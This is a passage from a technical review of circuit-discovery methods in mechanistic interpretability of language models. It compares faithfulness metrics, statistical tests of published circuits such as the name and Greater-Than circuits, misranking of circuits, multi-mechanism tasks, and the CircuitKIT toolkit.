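Other tests make other choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components or edges, what values to use, which token positions to change, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene inside or outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Four of them show the variety:

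| Circuit study | What the researchers replaced | New values | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Heads outside the circuit | Averages | Specific ones |
| ACDC | Edges outside the circuit | Corrupted | All |
| Greater-Than | Paths outside the circuit | Corrupted | All |
| Docstrings | Heads inside the circuit | Clean, in a corrupted run | All |

The docstring test is more lenient than the ACDC test in one respect. When a researcher restores a head in a corrupted run, every later component receives the clean information, including components that the circuit doesn't connect to that head. The ACDC test blocks those routes by corrupting every edge outside the circuit. A circuit with missing edges could therefore pass the docstring test but fail the ACDC test.

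The replacement values also change what the circuit has to do. Average values keep the information that is the same in every prompt, such as the grammar of a sentence template, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Zeros remove that information too.

Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit, the docstring circuit and a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. They found that small, reasonable changes in the test often changed the faithfulness score significantly. They don't recommend any one test as correct, because each defines a slightly different task. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test, and scores from different papers may not be comparable.

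### Published circuits under statistical tests

A faithfulness score also doesn't say how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into pass-or-fail tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if its share is clearly outside 40 to 60%.
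- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much irrelevant edges matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
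|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstrings, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the full model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass.

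The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Some of these extra edges are probably there because Conmy and colleagues' edge lists are approximate.

The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The name and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Knocking out any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than knocking out random edges outside that circuit. But the size of the damage doesn't show how complete a circuit is, because with corrupted values, knocking out the name or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model.

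### When the worse circuit gets the better score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) checks whether a score that depends on the test still ranks circuits correctly. It runs EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask over edges 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks (names, Greater-Than, docstrings and three-letter acronyms) have published circuits in ordinary trained models. The other ten use small models built to contain known circuits. Every run has to return a circuit the same size as the published or known one.

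The researchers then compared pairs of circuits that the same method had found for the same task. They computed faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 different prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead counted any valid later year as correct. The "worse" circuit is the one that scored lower on this second test. Its mechanism is not necessarily less accurate, because a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

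The table shows how often the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score, followed by how many percentage points worse it was on average in those cases.

| Method | Published circuits | Known circuits |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 7.2% (0.32) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 2.5% (0.11) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 8.4% (0.34) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (1.96) | 16.2% (0.12) |

Most of these mistakes have little effect. The second test used three sets of replacement values for each of the 100 prompts. On a task with one answer per prompt, a difference of one percentage point is only three answers out of 300, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

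Others may come from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but picks the wrong name. A circuit that gives 0.90 and 0.10 picks the right name with a divergence of 0.49. The first circuit is worse at matching answers, although many researchers would call it the better description of the model.

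The rates also don't show which method is most reliable. If a method's circuits are all about equally good, most pairs are close and easy to put in the wrong order. Exact ties count as correct, which lowers the rate for EAP-IG on the known circuits because most of its circuits there matched every answer.

Errors were larger when the faithfulness test replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other prompts. In a separate experiment that used no search method, the researchers swapped edges in and out of the published Greater-Than circuit. With zeros, the worse of two edited circuits had the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs, and it was 25.5 points worse on average. With values from other prompts, this happened in 4.4% of pairs, and the circuit was 1.2 points worse on average.

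The researchers suspect that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so the score partly measures how well the circuit works on unusual inputs. To test this, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the order in 96 of them, and the same restorations also worked on new prompts. Since they could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, the result shows that the replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they are the main cause.

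These runs are another comparison of the methods at equal circuit size. On the ten models with known circuits, EAP-IG's circuits gave the same answer as the full model at least 99.7% of the time on average for every task. ACDC measures each effect exactly, but its averages were lower, from 96.6 to 99.4%. EAP's ranged from 25.8 to 99.7%. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG averaged 98.1%, ACDC 94.7%, EAP 90.5% and the learned mask 85.6%. The learned mask may have needed more training, since it had at most 300 updates, a tenth of what Edge Pruning used on GPT-2 small.

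### One dataset, several mechanisms

All these comparisons ask for one circuit per task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts need more than one mechanism. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must say what one box contains. They then used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B:

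| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful as the separate ones, so its faithfulness score does not indicate that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

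Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the name task, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the box task in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

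The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. All nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. The researchers allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but using a new sample of the same kind of prompt to find a circuit also changes the circuit. This variation may cause some of the failures.

Sun found similar divisions in addition. He split the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, scored all the edges of Gemma-2-2B on each group and compared the rankings. When he treated groups as equivalent if their rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, he found roughly five families, such as sums whose first number has more digits. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the families probably reflect a real difference in how it adds.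 But the number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there was only one, and as the cut-off approached 1, every group became its own family.

### Consistent or specific

Besides comparing circuits between tasks, Li and Subramani measured how consistent circuits are across prompts for the same task. For each prompt, they calculated the share of its circuit's components that were important on at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for circuits of heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% for circuits of neurons.

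The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because EAP-IG's circuits with the top 10% of components in Gemma-2-2B include most of the model's MLPs whatever the task. The model has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP each, or 234 components, so such a circuit has about 23. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLPs. Two circuits that each have 22 of the 26 MLPs must share at least 18.

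The results here also depend on the method. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's, but with relevance patching it lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more. For most tasks, removing the circuits still did more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs. Boolean logic was an exception, since its circuits were highly consistent but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

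A better search would solve only some of these problems. When two methods find different circuits for the same task in the same model, at least part of the difference comes from the methods. The overlap between tasks in Gemma comes largely from treating a whole MLP as one component. But even a perfect search would return one circuit for a mixture of addition and box problems, because the researcher asked for a single circuit covering both.

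The evidence that single tasks contain several mechanisms is more mixed. A circuit that transfers in only one direction could be part of a larger mechanism that some prompts use more fully than others. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total. A task could still have a single circuit, but researchers have to test for this, for instance by finding circuits for separate groups of prompts and trying each on the others. Rai and colleagues propose forming the groups automatically by clustering prompts with similar edge scores, and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

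### What a toolkit makes cheaper

Researchers used to need separate programs with incompatible file formats to run several methods and tests. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which runs 13 circuit-finding methods through one interface. A researcher can find a circuit and run six checks on it with four lines of code. The developers have tested six of the methods on four model families. They have tested the other seven, including exact edge patching and relevance patching, only on the name task in GPT-2.

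CircuitKIT can also turn a table of questions and answers into pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Writing these pairs by hand has been a major obstacle to studying new tasks. Two of CircuitKIT's methods need no corrupted prompts.

This saves a researcher's time, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes a method needs or show which of the six checks to believe when they disagree. Seth and colleagues report several checks because a different replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. With automatic pairing, the researcher also still has to decide what the circuit is supposed to explain. Patching will find components that track the position of the right answer if the software changes the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, but components that handle the labels if it changes the letters that label the answers.
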